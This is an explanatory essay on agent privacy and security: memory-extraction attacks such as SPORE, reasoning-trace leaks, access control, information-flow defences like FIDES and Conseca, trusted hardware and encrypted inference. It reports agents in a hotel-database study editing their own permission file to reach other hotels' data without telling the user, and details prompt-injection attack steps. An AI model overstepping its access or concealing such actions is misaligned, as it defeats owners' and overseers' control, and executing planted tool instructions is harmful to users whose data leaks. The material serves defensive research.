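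Both agents kept all users' records in one shared memory. Many companies now keep each user's memory separate, which prevents this attack because an attacker can retrieve only their own records. Gao and colleagues got around that separation by attacking through a tool. When an agent calls an outside service, it often includes facts from memory, such as a patient's condition when it books an appointment. A malicious service can exploit this to collect much more information than the appointment requires.

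Their attack, SPORE, works in three stages:

1. When the agent first calls the malicious tool, the tool's response includes an instruction to send back what the agent remembers. This instruction stays in the agent's short-term memory.
2. Each later response contains only a topic. The agent searches the user's memory for that topic and sends the results to the tool, which chooses the next topic to reach records it hasn't yet seen.
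3. Before the agent reaches its limit on tool calls, the tool leaves text in memory that can restart the process in a later conversation.

Separating the instruction from the topics matters because the agent uses the tool's whole response as its search query. If every response contains the same long instruction, the search keeps returning similar records. When Gao and colleagues adapted MEXTRA to work through a tool, it extracted about 3% of the records.

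In tests on a memory of 200 medical records, with 200 user requests that called the malicious tool, SPORE extracted 80.0% of the records with GPT-5-mini, 75.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 69.0% with DeepSeek-chat. The best adapted method extracted between 17.5% and 32.5%. These tests didn't use the third stage, because the tool already had plenty of opportunities to extract records. With the third stage and only 20 such requests, SPORE extracted 47.0%.

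The researchers built the agents they tested. Some victims would have noticed a problem, because with GPT-5-mini the user got a proper answer to their original request only 61.5% of the time during the attack. A memory system that filters and summarizes what it retrieves cut the extraction rate to 55.0%. Stopping the leak more reliably would require checking what the agent puts into its tool calls, which is one purpose of information-flow control.

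An agent can also reveal private information from its memory without being attacked, by misjudging what a recipient should know. A user might want an assistant to tell a doctor about a medication but not mention it to a restaurant. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all keep memories across conversations (*PersistBench*, 2026). The CIMemories benchmark (Mireshghallah et al., 2025) tests whether models share or withhold 147 personal attributes appropriately. Frontier models had violation rates of up to 69% on the benchmark, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026).

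### Reasoning traces

A model that withholds a secret from its answer may still write the secret down in its reasoning. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 13 open models, with and without built-in reasoning. The researchers invented 20 people, each with 26 personal details such as age and health conditions, and placed each person in eight situations, such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment. Each of the 4,160 prompts asked for one detail about one person in one situation. The model had to decide whether sharing that detail was appropriate, and the researchers instructed it to use placeholders for personal data in its reasoning.

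The eight reasoning models mostly ignored this instruction. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of traces contained real personal data. DeepSeek-R1 used placeholders most often, but in only about 5% of its traces. A manual review of 100 leaking traces found that the most common cause, at about 75%, was simple recall. For example, when asked for someone's age, the model wrote it down and then considered whether to share it.

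An agent's reasoning trace can reach outsiders in several ways. Some models mistakenly continue their reasoning in the answer, which happened in 5.55% of outputs on average and 26.4% for the worst model. An attacker can also plant an instruction to repeat the reasoning. In 24.7% of cases, this revealed at least one personal detail that a similar attack on the system prompt had not. Software that displays or logs the trace exposes it without any attack. Encrypting the trace doesn't always protect it, since outsiders decoded secrets from encrypted reasoning in 2026.

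Newer models have the same weakness. Otroshi Shahreza tested four model families that can reason before answering and found that, depending on the model, 3% to 49% of replies leaked a protected record in the reasoning but not in the answer. Turning reasoning on reduced leaks in Qwen3 8B's answers from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies then leaked the record in the reasoning, the answer or both. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B reproduced protected records in up to 32% of replies to questions unrelated to personal data. Instructing the models not to repeat such data while reasoning made no significant difference for any of them.

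If software keeps a model's old reasoning in the conversation, a secret can also remain there after the original record is gone. Otroshi Shahreza removed the protected record after the first reply and asked the model what it had found. Olmo 3 7B repeated part of the secret in 8 of the 57 conversations where its earlier reasoning contained it. This demonstrates on a small scale the problem that Imgrund and colleagues describe with the deleted key.

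Longer reasoning makes a model less likely to disclose private information inappropriately in its answers, but more likely to include it in its reasoning trace. When Green and colleagues forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of answers without an inappropriate disclosure rose by 9.85 percentage points. The share of traces containing personal data also rose, by 12.35 points, which a test of the answers alone would miss.

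Removing the data from the trace also makes models less useful. Green and colleagues paused each model after it finished reasoning, replaced the personal details in its trace with placeholders, and then let it answer. On average, the models shared 8.13 percentage points fewer of the details they were supposed to share, while their privacy scores improved by only 3.13 points. Privacy didn't improve for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, because these models took the details from the prompt instead of the trace.

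## Restricting who can read and change an agent's internals

Wen's first remedy is access control, a set of rules enforced outside the model that determine who may read or change what. Security engineers often begin writing such rules with an access matrix, a table with a row for each party, a column for each thing to protect, and the permitted operations in the cells. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) traces the format to the operating systems of the 1960s and 1970s.

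The matrix below is one possible design for the buying agent. The owner is the factory whose money the agent spends, the operator is the company that runs the software, and the overseer is whoever checks the agent's conduct. R means the party may read the item, and W means the party may change it.

| | World model | Current beliefs | Goals | Memory | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | R | R | R, W | R, W | R |
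| Operator | R, W | – | R, W (outer limits only) | – | – |
| Overseer | R | R | R | R | R |
| Other agent | – | R (shared task only) | R, W (shared task only) | – | – |
| Counterparty | – | – | R (public commitments only) | – | – |
| Public | – | – | R (general rules only) | – | – |

No one listed in the table can write directly to the agent's current beliefs or its reasoning trace. Anyone may send the agent evidence, which it uses to update its beliefs. In the experiment by Okcu and colleagues, adding one sentence to a model's reasoning often changed what it did next, which is a good reason to block direct writes.

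Some of the other cells are debatable. The operator updates the model and sets outer limits, such as a ban on illegal purchases, but it doesn't need to know one factory's opinion of one supplier. Its engineers will want to see beliefs and memory when something breaks, and the owner could grant access during the repair. But whoever runs a machine can usually read what is on it, so the blanks in the operator's row depend on its promise not to look unless the data stay encrypted while in use.

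The overseer can read all of the agent's internals but can't change them. Wilson and colleagues might object, since they expect people to control more independent agents by adjusting the agents' preferences. The overseer can still stop the agent and ask the owner to change its goals. Someone who stole the overseer's login would learn a lot but couldn't change what the agent shops for.

In Wen's design, a higher agent uses a matrix to set a lower agent's goals for their shared task, and can send it starting beliefs as evidence. The higher agent doesn't need access to the lower agent's memory. Wen suggests that higher agents choose subcontractors by their record of prediction errors, so they can judge an agent's performance without seeing its beliefs.

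Counterparties see only the commitments that work because they are visible, such as the bank's block on any payment above 40.

The matrix follows the principle of least privilege, under which each party gets only the access its job requires. Wei and Xiong point out that this is harder with agents because the access they need depends on a plan they haven't made yet. An agent could write a report from records on the owner's own machine or send the same records to an outside analysis service. Permissions that exactly fit the second plan are still too broad, because the first plan discloses nothing. They would therefore compare plans before granting permissions. They would also keep passwords away from the agent by having a separate custodian hold the bank login and make each approved payment.

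Much of the agent software now in use lacks basic access control. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 live servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. About 41% offered their tools to anyone without requiring a login. The surveyors also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, a common login standard, and found at least one flaw in each.

### No reading up, no writing down

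An access matrix controls who can open a file, but not what they do with the contents afterwards. The Bell-LaPadula model, developed for military computers in the 1970s, deals with this by giving every document and every user a secrecy level and adding two rules:

- **No reading up.** Nobody can read material above their own level.
- **No writing down.** Nobody working with material at one level can write to a lower one.

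The second rule stops a cleared user, or a malicious program running under that user's name, from copying a secret into a public file.

*Security of AI Agents* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how an agent could break these rules with no attacker involved. An agent asked to send a file gets the file name wrong and sends a confidential document to someone without clearance. The paper classes this as reading up, because the recipient gets a document above their level. It is also writing down, because the agent has passed information to a lower level.

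The second rule, applied strictly, would stop the buying agent from doing its job. Because its price limit is secret and its messages to suppliers aren't, the agent couldn't send a supplier anything after reading the limit, even an offer of 40. The owner could instead keep the limit in a small separate program that reports only whether a given price is acceptable, so the agent could bargain without knowing the limit.

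An attacker who controls the agent could still find the limit by asking about one price after another, so the program also has to restrict how many prices it will judge, counted across all the owner's agents. Wei and Xiong warn that separate limits on each agent don't limit the task as a whole, since two agents allowed one purchase each can make two in total.

### The confused deputy

The matrix has no row for the agent itself, which has to read most of its own internals to work. A supplier with no access to them can still try to persuade the agent to read a secret and pass it on. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate access uses it on behalf of someone who has none.

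*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models are an especially difficult case. A model has access to more than the current request needs, and it may choose differently given the same input. Its instructions and data also arrive as one stream of text. The usual remedy is to make the program check whose authority it is using, but a model can't reliably tell its owner's instructions from a stranger's. Testing can't rule the problem out either, because passing any number of trials shows only that failures are rare.

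The designs below therefore leave the final decision to ordinary software outside the model. A filter on replies would have served this purpose for Quarkslab's client.

### Following information through the agent

Information-flow control labels data by secrecy and trust, and blocks actions that would move data in ways not permitted for its label. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system of this kind.

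Suppose the owner asks the buying agent to summarize a supplier's three latest emails and send the summary to the plant manager. One email contains a planted instruction to send the supplier the factory's price limit. FIDES would handle the task like this:

1. It labels the owner's request as trusted.
2. The agent fetches the emails. Their label is "untrusted", with the owner, the manager and the supplier as permitted readers.
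3. Adding untrusted text to the conversation would make the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES therefore stores the emails in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
4. The planning model asks a second, quarantined model to summarize the variable. This model reads the planted instruction but has no tools, so it can't send anything. The summary goes into another variable with the same label as the emails.
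5. The planning model asks to send that variable to the manager. Before the message goes out, a program checks that no untrusted text influenced the choice of tool or recipient, and that the manager is a permitted reader. Both are true, so it sends the message.

The planted instruction could still spoil the summary, for example by making the quarantined model leave it empty. An owner could prevent this by requiring the contents of messages to be trusted as well, but then the agent couldn't send summaries of outsiders' emails.

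When FIDES combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both can read the result. If a note draws on the price limit, which only the owner and manager may read, and on an email that the supplier may also read, its readers are

{owner, manager} ∩ {owner, manager, supplier} = {owner, manager}

and the program will refuse to send it to the supplier. This is the rule against writing down, applied to each piece of data.

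Some tasks depend on what the untrusted text contains. For example, the owner might want the part ordered only if an email confirms delivery by Friday. The quarantined model can then answer only true or false, and the planning model reads that one bit. An attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit, so the owner may decide to let the agent act on it, although the supplier can still lie about the delivery date. This kind of information-flow control makes it hard for outsiders to instruct the agent, but it does little against the forged reports described earlier.

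### What FIDES blocks and what it costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. The attacker knew which tools the agent had and planted instructions to use them. With GPT-4o as the model and the checks turned off, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The checks provide the security, and the variables let the agent get more work done while the checks are on.

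| Tasks completed without an attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent, checks on | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, checks on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The result of zero successful attacks slightly overstates how well the defence would work in practice. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but an owner labelling real data wouldn't have a list of the fields that attacks use.

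Most of the tasks that FIDES failed were ones it was meant to block. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so the agent can no longer schedule a payment or change the user's details. Other failures were GPT-4o's mistakes, such as mixing up variable names or fetching a list of Slack channels it didn't need. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a stronger model. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but FIDES would still block tasks that require following instructions in an untrusted file.

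One success was accidental. A user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent never read the untrusted transaction descriptions, but it judged a large transaction suspicious and changed the password. The rules allowed the change because the agent had read only trusted data.

FIDES doesn't depend on keeping the agent's goals secret. Costa and colleagues assume that the agent's configuration, including its model, system messages and tool descriptions, is "trusted and public". If the labels are right and FIDES checks every tool call, a supplier who has read all of this still can't use a planted email to make the agent send confidential data.

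Because of the same assumption, FIDES doesn't hide goals by default. It normally labels the system message and the user's request as public, so a price limit written in either could go to anyone. An owner who wants to protect the limit has to label it as confidential. The benchmark provides little evidence of how well the agent would work after that, because in those tests FIDES moved data into variables only if it was untrusted, whether or not it was secret.

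### Writing rules for one task at a time

FIDES uses general rules about where data came from, whereas *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes writing new rules for each task. In its system, Conseca, a language model writes the rules before the agent starts. The model receives the user's request and whatever context the developer trusts, such as a list of email addresses, but no emails or files that an outsider could have written. An ordinary program then checks every action against the rules. When it blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason so that the agent can try something else.

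For example, a user called Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The rules let it send email only from Alice's account, only to addresses at her company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. They don't let it delete anything, because the task doesn't require deletion.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no rules, 12.2 with a fixed rule against deleting, 12.0 with Conseca, and none with a fixed rule against changing anything. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security flaws to an employee. Without rules, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

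That exception reflects a limit that Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge. A model that can't see untrusted text can't predict which actions the text will properly require, so tasks like "do what my manager's email asks" are hard for Conseca as well as FIDES. The quality of the rules also depends on how well the model understands what the user wants.

The two systems would catch different mistakes. Conseca's rules for Alice cover the sender, recipient and subject line, so the agent could put a confidential figure in the body of a permitted email. FIDES would block that if the figure had the right label. FIDES might let an agent delete a folder after misreading a trusted request, but Conseca would refuse if the task didn't involve deleting anything.

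### Removing the question

Baig and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls the model and chooses every tool call. They try to make sure that none of those calls can reach another customer's data.

Baig and colleagues run hotel software that serves many hotels from one database. In the usual design, the agent names the hotel whose bookings it wants, and the server checks that the user has access to that hotel. But a manager may have access to several hotels while working on only one. An attacker who controls the agent can then get data on all of them, and every check will pass. Their alternative is a tool that doesn't accept a hotel's name. The server takes the list of permitted hotels from a digitally signed credential, and the agent has no way to request data on any others.

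The researchers compared designs in 373 trials with eight model configurations. Each agent worked for a user who had access to three hotels, but the task was supposed to involve only one. In some trials, the user gave a plausible excuse for wanting another hotel's figures.

| Design | Trials with the excuse | Trials that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent names the hotel, server checks access | 41 | 26 |
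| Same, plus an instruction to stay with one hotel | 33 | 0 |
| Tool has no field for the hotel | 56 | 12 |

In the first design, 26 agents asked for the other hotel's data, and the server gave it to all of them. Claude leaked in all 18 trials without the added instruction and in none of the 18 trials with it. But Baig and colleagues didn't test the instruction on Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4-mini, the models that were easiest to manipulate with cruder attacks.

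The 12 leaks in the third design happened because agents used their command line to edit or replace the ordinary file where the test stored the user's permissions. The tool itself never accepted a request for another hotel. Gemini changed the file in 11 of 13 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 1 of 13, and neither told the user. The hotel company's real system uses signed credentials, which an agent can't forge in this way. When Baig and colleagues sent that system altered and unsigned credentials, it rejected them all.

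Restricting access suits the memory column of the matrix. If an agent's memory search has no field for a user's name and the server takes the name from the login, an attacker can't request someone else's records. Restricting access doesn't protect the buyer's price limit, because the agent works for the buyer and already has access to the limit.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves a more general guarantee for agents that look for security holes in websites. A monitor outside the model checks each network request, file access and program launch against a contract that lists the permitted targets, actions, budget and recipients of findings. If all of these operations pass through the monitor, the agent can't break the contract, even if the model is hostile.

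They also consider an attacker who sees everything the agent does. The monitor can still keep the agent's actions within the contract, but it can't keep the interaction secret. The supplier is in a similar position because it sees every offer and question the buying agent sends. Alavi and Nozari's shopping experiments suggest how much such a conversation can reveal.

### Where the guarantees stop

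All of these systems depend on correct labels or rules, but real data are messy. FIDES treats an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although someone may have shared it more widely. In the hotel database, 15.72% of the rows in one set of bookings were linked to a different hotel's customer records. Every such record that Baig and colleagues inspected contained a name and a telephone number. Software that filtered the bookings by hotel but did not filter the linked records would have disclosed those records.

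An agent's choice of action can also reveal a secret that it never sends. FIDES controls what each message contains, but someone who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may work out some of what it has read. For example, if the buying agent asks for another report when the price is 60, the supplier can infer that the agent isn't yet convinced. The timing and size of messages can also reveal information. To prevent all these leaks, the system would have to forbid almost every visible action after the agent has read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

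In FIDES, a summary keeps the confidentiality label of whatever went into it, so an agent can't make a secret public by rewording it. But the system can't detect whether the summary actually contains the secret, so a harmless sentence may be labelled confidential because the model had already processed something confidential. If the summary goes to another company's agent, the label may not go with it. According to Wei and Xiong, neither MCP nor A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, has a built-in field for such labels. They propose that the receiver treat unlabelled text as being as secret as its most secret possible source.

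David and colleagues' monitor relies on each tool to declare what kind of data it is sending and where. If a tool makes a wrong declaration, or the agent hides a secret inside a permitted message, the proof doesn't apply.

### Overseers and hidden reasoning

An owner's login gives access to one agent, but an overseer who checks a thousand agents may have a login that gives access to all of them. This makes the overseer's login a better target for a thief. Revoking a stolen login stops further reading, but the thief still knows what they have already read.

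The theft of a login may also be hard to detect from the logs. In Baig and colleagues' tests, some agents used the session file of a neighbouring trial, and the log recorded their actions under that trial's name. If someone used a login stolen from an overseer, the log would likewise record their actions under the overseer's name.

Overseers don't always need to read everything. Wei and Xiong's design blocks forbidden actions without reading the model's reasoning. But finding out why an agent keeps attempting such actions, or whether it has misunderstood its goals, requires reading its beliefs and reasoning. An automated monitor could read every trace and give a person access to only the suspicious ones. If it flagged 100 traces out of 10,000, a thief with that person's login would get only those 100. The monitor would still have access to all 10,000, and nobody would look at the suspicious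 traces it missed.

Many commercial developers already divide access to the reasoning trace in roughly this way. They keep the raw text for their own monitoring and show users a summary. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning and cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring that reasoning. The competitive concern is that rivals could train their own models on the traces, a form of distillation.

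Hiding reasoning from users can also help with monitoring. Reasoning is most useful to an overseer when the developer hasn't trained the model to make it look good. If users could read the reasoning, the developer would be under pressure to train the model to keep it polite and inoffensive, and the model might learn to leave out what an overseer most needs to see. Green and colleagues found personal data in reasoning traces, which gives developers another reason not to display them.

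Users lose a way to check the agent's work when they can't see its raw reasoning. If the buying agent overpays because it took a copied report for new evidence, the raw reasoning might show the mistake, but a summary that lists two good reports in support of the purchase would hide it. The factory's owner also can't check whether a "Sponsored" tag affected the choice, and an outside auditor has to rely on the developer's account. Under the matrix above, the owner may read the trace, but a factory that rents its agent from one of these developers usually couldn't.

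## Calculating with encrypted beliefs and goals

The blanks in the operator's row of the access matrix depend on the operator's promise not to look. Wen's second remedy, belief encryption, would make that promise unnecessary if the operator couldn't read the agent's beliefs and goals without a key. How much protection it gives depends on when the beliefs and goals must be decrypted.

Encryption at rest protects a stored file, so a thief who takes the disk can't read it. Encryption in transit protects a message on its way from one computer to another. Both are routine, and both end when a program needs the data. To judge an offer of 70, an ordinary agent has to load its beliefs and price limit into memory in readable form, and whoever controls the machine can copy them at that moment. (The encrypted reasoning blocks that some commercial developers send to users have the same limit, since the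 developer decrypts them before the model continues.)

Only encryption in use protects beliefs while the agent is thinking. One method is homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on data without decrypting it. The other is a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor that decrypts the data but is designed to stop the machine's operator from seeing it.

### Updating a belief without reading it

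Suppose three other factories have dealt with the supplier and are willing to report on it, but they don't want the company that runs the buying agent to see what they wrote. As before, the buyer starts at even odds, a good report multiplies them by 4.5 and a bad one divides them by 8. Taking logarithms turns both into additions:

- after a good report, new log-odds = old log-odds + ln 4.5 ≈ old log-odds + 1.504
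- after a bad report, new log-odds = old log-odds − ln 8 ≈ old log-odds − 2.079

Even odds correspond to log-odds of 0, so the buyer's belief is just a running total. An additively homomorphic scheme can keep such a total without reading it. In the best-known one, which the cryptographer Pascal Paillier published in 1999, the public key n is the product of two large secret primes. To encrypt a whole number m, the sender picks a random number r and calculates

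E(m) = (1 + n)ᵐ × rⁿ mod n²

If a second sender encrypts b with a random number s, multiplying the two results adds the hidden numbers:

E(a) × E(b) = (1 + n)ᵃ⁺ᵇ × (rs)ⁿ mod n² = an encryption of a + b

Only someone who knows the primes can decrypt it. The buying agent could use the scheme like this, with all the log-odds multiplied by 1,000 to make them whole numbers:

1. The owner publishes n, keeps the primes, and gives the operator an encrypted 0 as the starting belief.
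2. Each factory encrypts 1,504 for a good report or −2,079 for a bad one, and sends it to the operator.
3. The operator multiplies everything together. With two good reports and one bad one, the result is an encrypted 929, which means a probability of 0.717 that the supplier is reliable.

The operator has updated a belief it can't read. If the operator passes only the total to the owner, the owner can work out that one report was bad but not who wrote it.

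The reports also have to arrive encrypted. An operator that saw them in plain text and knew the observation model could do the same sum itself, so encrypting the running total would hide only the starting belief.

This encryption also keeps people from reading the buyer's beliefs but not from changing them. Anyone can encrypt a number with the public key, so a supplier posing as a former customer could send an encrypted 5,000. If the buyer started from even odds, that report alone would raise its reservation price to 99.3. The operator could do the same without learning what the buyer believes. Copied reports also become harder to catch, because the random number makes two encryptions of the same report look unrelated. The system would need signatures from known customers, a proof that each hidden number is one of the two permitted values, and a check for copied reports before encryption.

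### Turning the belief into a decision

At a price of 70, the buyer should buy if its log-odds are above ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.847. The owner can encrypt this threshold too, which hides the goal behind it, and the operator can subtract it from the belief. In the example, the result is an encrypted 82, which is positive, so the agent should buy. But the operator can't use addition alone to find out whether a hidden number is positive.

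The operator cannot test the sign by itself. If it could, it could find the belief by subtracting one threshold after another until the sign changed. Someone with the key therefore has to take part in the test. The simplest solution is for the owner to decrypt the result, but then the owner's computer has to be available for every decision. Alternatively, the owner and the operator can run a longer protocol, exchanging encrypted messages until they learn the sign and nothing else.

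The supplier then sees the decision. Suppose it knows that the buyer started at even odds and has received exactly two reports. One good and one bad report would put the log-odds at −0.575, well below the threshold. If the buyer accepts 70, both reports must have been good, so the supplier learns the buyer's exact belief without breaking any encryption. It also learns that it could have asked for up to 95.3.

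Planning requires multiplication as well as addition. To decide whether another report is worth requesting, the agent has to multiply probabilities by values, and both may be secret. Fully homomorphic encryption allows both operations, which is in principle enough for any calculation, but it is much slower than encryption that allows only addition.

### Controllers that run on someone else's computer

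Engineers have worked on a similar problem for factories and power plants, whose owners want to run the controller on a rented computer without revealing what the plant is doing. *Encrypted control for networked systems* (2020), an introduction for non-cryptographers, describes several designs.

The simplest encrypted controllers are linear. For example, a heating controller might set the power to k times the gap between the target temperature and the measured one. Paillier's scheme can add encrypted numbers, so it can also multiply an encrypted number by a known one, since multiplying by 3 is the same as adding three copies of the number. The rented computer can therefore work with an encrypted temperature as long as it knows k. But the owner chose k using a model of the plant and an objective, such as comfort or low fuel use, so k reveals something about both. Other designs use a scheme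 that can multiply encrypted numbers but can't add them. This lets the computer work with an encrypted k, but if there are several measurements, it has to leave the final addition to the plant.

Model predictive control is closer to what an AI agent does. The controller uses a model to predict how the system it controls will respond to various actions, then picks the action that best meets its objective. In *Safety and Security* (2026), an experimental study of encrypted model predictive control, a cloud computer uses fully homomorphic encryption to evaluate a polynomial control law, a formula that turns encrypted measurements into encrypted commands.

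If the owner works out such a formula in advance, the cloud computer never needs the model or the objective, although unencrypted coefficients would reveal something about them. This makes encrypted control the closest working technique to belief encryption. It suits agents whose behaviour a short formula can describe, like the buyer with its running total. An agent that reasons in plain language needs an entire language model to run under encryption.

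### Running a language model on encrypted text

*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes THEMIS, a system that runs Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on encrypted prompts. The user's computer converts the prompt into numbers, encrypts them and sends them to the server. The server puts them through all 32 layers of the model and returns an encrypted result, which only the user can decrypt.

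Each layer mostly performs additions and multiplications, which the encryption allows. Other steps, such as division and exponentials, can't be done directly, so the researchers approximate them with polynomials. The encryption also allows only a limited number of multiplications before the server has to run bootstrapping, a computationally intensive operation that makes further multiplications possible.

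Processing a prompt of 128 tokens took 366.4 seconds on one Nvidia H100 chip, compared with 1,651.9 seconds for an earlier method that the researchers adapted to the same model. The polynomials raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, only slightly, from 12.67 to 12.79. Fan and colleagues measured this without encryption and don't give the figure for the encrypted version. In a separate check, three encrypted runs of one prompt all produced the expected next token.

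A model also has to write its answer one token at a time. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reuses encrypted results from earlier tokens, and estimates that the same model would need just under 100 seconds for each new token. At that rate, a 500-token reasoning trace would take about 14 hours. The buyer could perhaps wait that long for a machine part, but not during a negotiation.

Other systems split each secret number into random-looking shares and give them to two or three computers, which calculate together. None of them can read the data unless they pool their shares. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems of both kinds and projects the resources they would need for a larger model.

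| Time for one token | Tested on 7 to 13 billion parameters | Projected for 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Shares held by two computers, with a trusted helper preparing keys | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Shares held by three computers | 164 seconds | 27 minutes |
| Two computers combining shares and homomorphic encryption | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| Homomorphic encryption only, one request | 28 minutes | 4 hours |
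| Homomorphic encryption only, average over 32 requests | 52 seconds | 7.6 minutes |

An ordinary server needs tens of milliseconds per token for a model of that size. The first row also leaves out preparation, which would require delivering about 1.4 terabytes of keys for the larger model. The rows can't be ranked fairly because the systems differ in hardware, security assumptions and what their measurements include. Of the 1,891 possible pairs among the 62 systems, Das and colleagues judged only one directly comparable.

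The largest model run under full cryptographic protection grew from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 13 billion in 2024 and then stayed at that size, while ordinary models passed a trillion. Individual systems have become much faster, but an owner who wants to encrypt an agent's beliefs today still has to accept a long wait and a much weaker model.

In THEMIS, the server holds the model's weights in plain text, so the operator can still inspect everything that training put there, including much of the agent's world model and some of its goals. The protection covers only the prompt and whatever the model calculates from it, which would include the buyer's price limit and its current beliefs. Of the 62 systems, 55 also assume that the other computers follow the protocol and only try to learn what they can, which excludes an operator that deliberately returns a wrong answer.

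Agents face a further difficulty because they act between reasoning steps. If the model outputs an encrypted instruction to send an offer, the operator can't carry it out. The owner's computer has to decrypt each instruction, carry it out, encrypt the result and send it back, so the owner ends up running much of the agent.

### Letting an agent handle data it can't read

A language model can sometimes run unencrypted while working with encrypted data. In 2024, He and colleagues tested agents that worked this way, with only certain items encrypted. For calculations, the agent got a list of encrypted numbers and tools for adding and multiplying them. The model had to pick the right numbers and the right tool, and software outside the model decrypted the answer. For text, the agent had to extract a given piece from a scrambled string. Each agent attempted 100 random tasks.

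| | With encrypted data | With plain data |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85% | 99% |
| Calculation, GPT-4 Turbo | 89% | 94% |
| Cutting text, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 49% | 47% |
| Cutting text, GPT-4 Turbo | 55% | 57% |

These models are long out of date, and their poor results at cutting text had little to do with encryption. The design is still useful because it lets an agent handle private data without reading it, for example when passing a bank account number to a payment tool.

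The text half of the test is weaker evidence because the researchers scrambled the strings with a simple substitution cipher, which replaces each character with another. They had little choice, because their definition requires that cutting a piece out of the encrypted text give the same result as encrypting that piece by itself. When the piece is one character long, this means each character must have the same replacement wherever it appears. Anyone who learns one account number and its scrambled version can then read most of the digits in all the others.

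Neither method helps when the agent has to understand the data. A buyer that can't read a report's text can't judge whether the report is plausible or copied.

### Protected hardware

A trusted execution environment avoids the slowdown because the processor decrypts the data internally before calculating with it. Nvidia's H100 chip brought this protection to AI workloads in 2023, and by 2024 the three largest cloud companies were all promoting it for AI, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk.

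For the buying agent, it would work like this:

1. The processor measures the software it has loaded and signs a statement about it, called an attestation, with a key built into the hardware.
2. The owner checks the signature and confirms that the software is the agent they expected.
3. The owner sends the price limit and other secrets, encrypted so that only the protected area can read them.

The security of a trusted execution environment depends on its attestation key staying inside the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack that extracts such keys. The attacker places a small device between a memory chip and its slot to record all the data that passes through. The equipment costs less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). The attack works because Intel and AMD processors encrypt memory deterministically,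 so the same data in the same place always looks the same when encrypted. An observer can therefore learn to recognize values without decrypting them.

Two attacks published a month earlier, Battering RAM and Wiretap, worked only on an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on the current type, DDR5, and takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). It also defeats Nvidia's protection by using stolen keys, without attacking the Nvidia chip directly. An operator with such a key can sign a false attestation for a machine that has no protection. The buying agent's owner would find the signature valid and send the price limit to a computer where the operator can read it.

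The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of the core of its operating system. Most outsiders, such as a remote supplier, have neither, so the hardware still protects against them. But the operator has both, and a dishonest employee in its data centre might too. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue a fix. Physical access is also not always necessary. Unmitigated Risk's timeline includes CacheWarp, a software-only attack from 2023 that broke the integrity of AMD's protection, and HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted a model's weights.

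This hardware is useful to an owner who trusts the operator as a company but worries about hackers. It gives less protection from the operator itself than the advertising suggests.

### The lattice results of November 2026

Homomorphic encryption has no such hardware weakness, but its security relies on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. For the main fully homomorphic schemes, BFV, BGV and CKKS, the problem is Ring-LWE, as *Leveled homomorphic encryption schemes for homomorphic encryption standard* explains. Roughly, the attacker has to recover a secret from equations with small random errors. The equations' algebraic structure makes the encryption efficient but might also help an attacker. Both THEMIS and Cachemir use CKKS.

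On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some problems of this type. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson concluded that Ring-LWE no longer counts as hard for quantum computers in theory, though the attack is impractical (Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, wrote this before the paper appeared and assumed that the result was correct). The algorithm's running time is about

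n^O(log n)

where n, the degree, measures the size of each structured component, and the number of components stays fixed. This grows far more slowly than an exponential. If n rises from 256 to 65,536, the exponent in an attack that takes time 2ⁿ becomes 256 times larger. Here the corresponding exponent, which is proportional to (log n)², becomes only four times larger.

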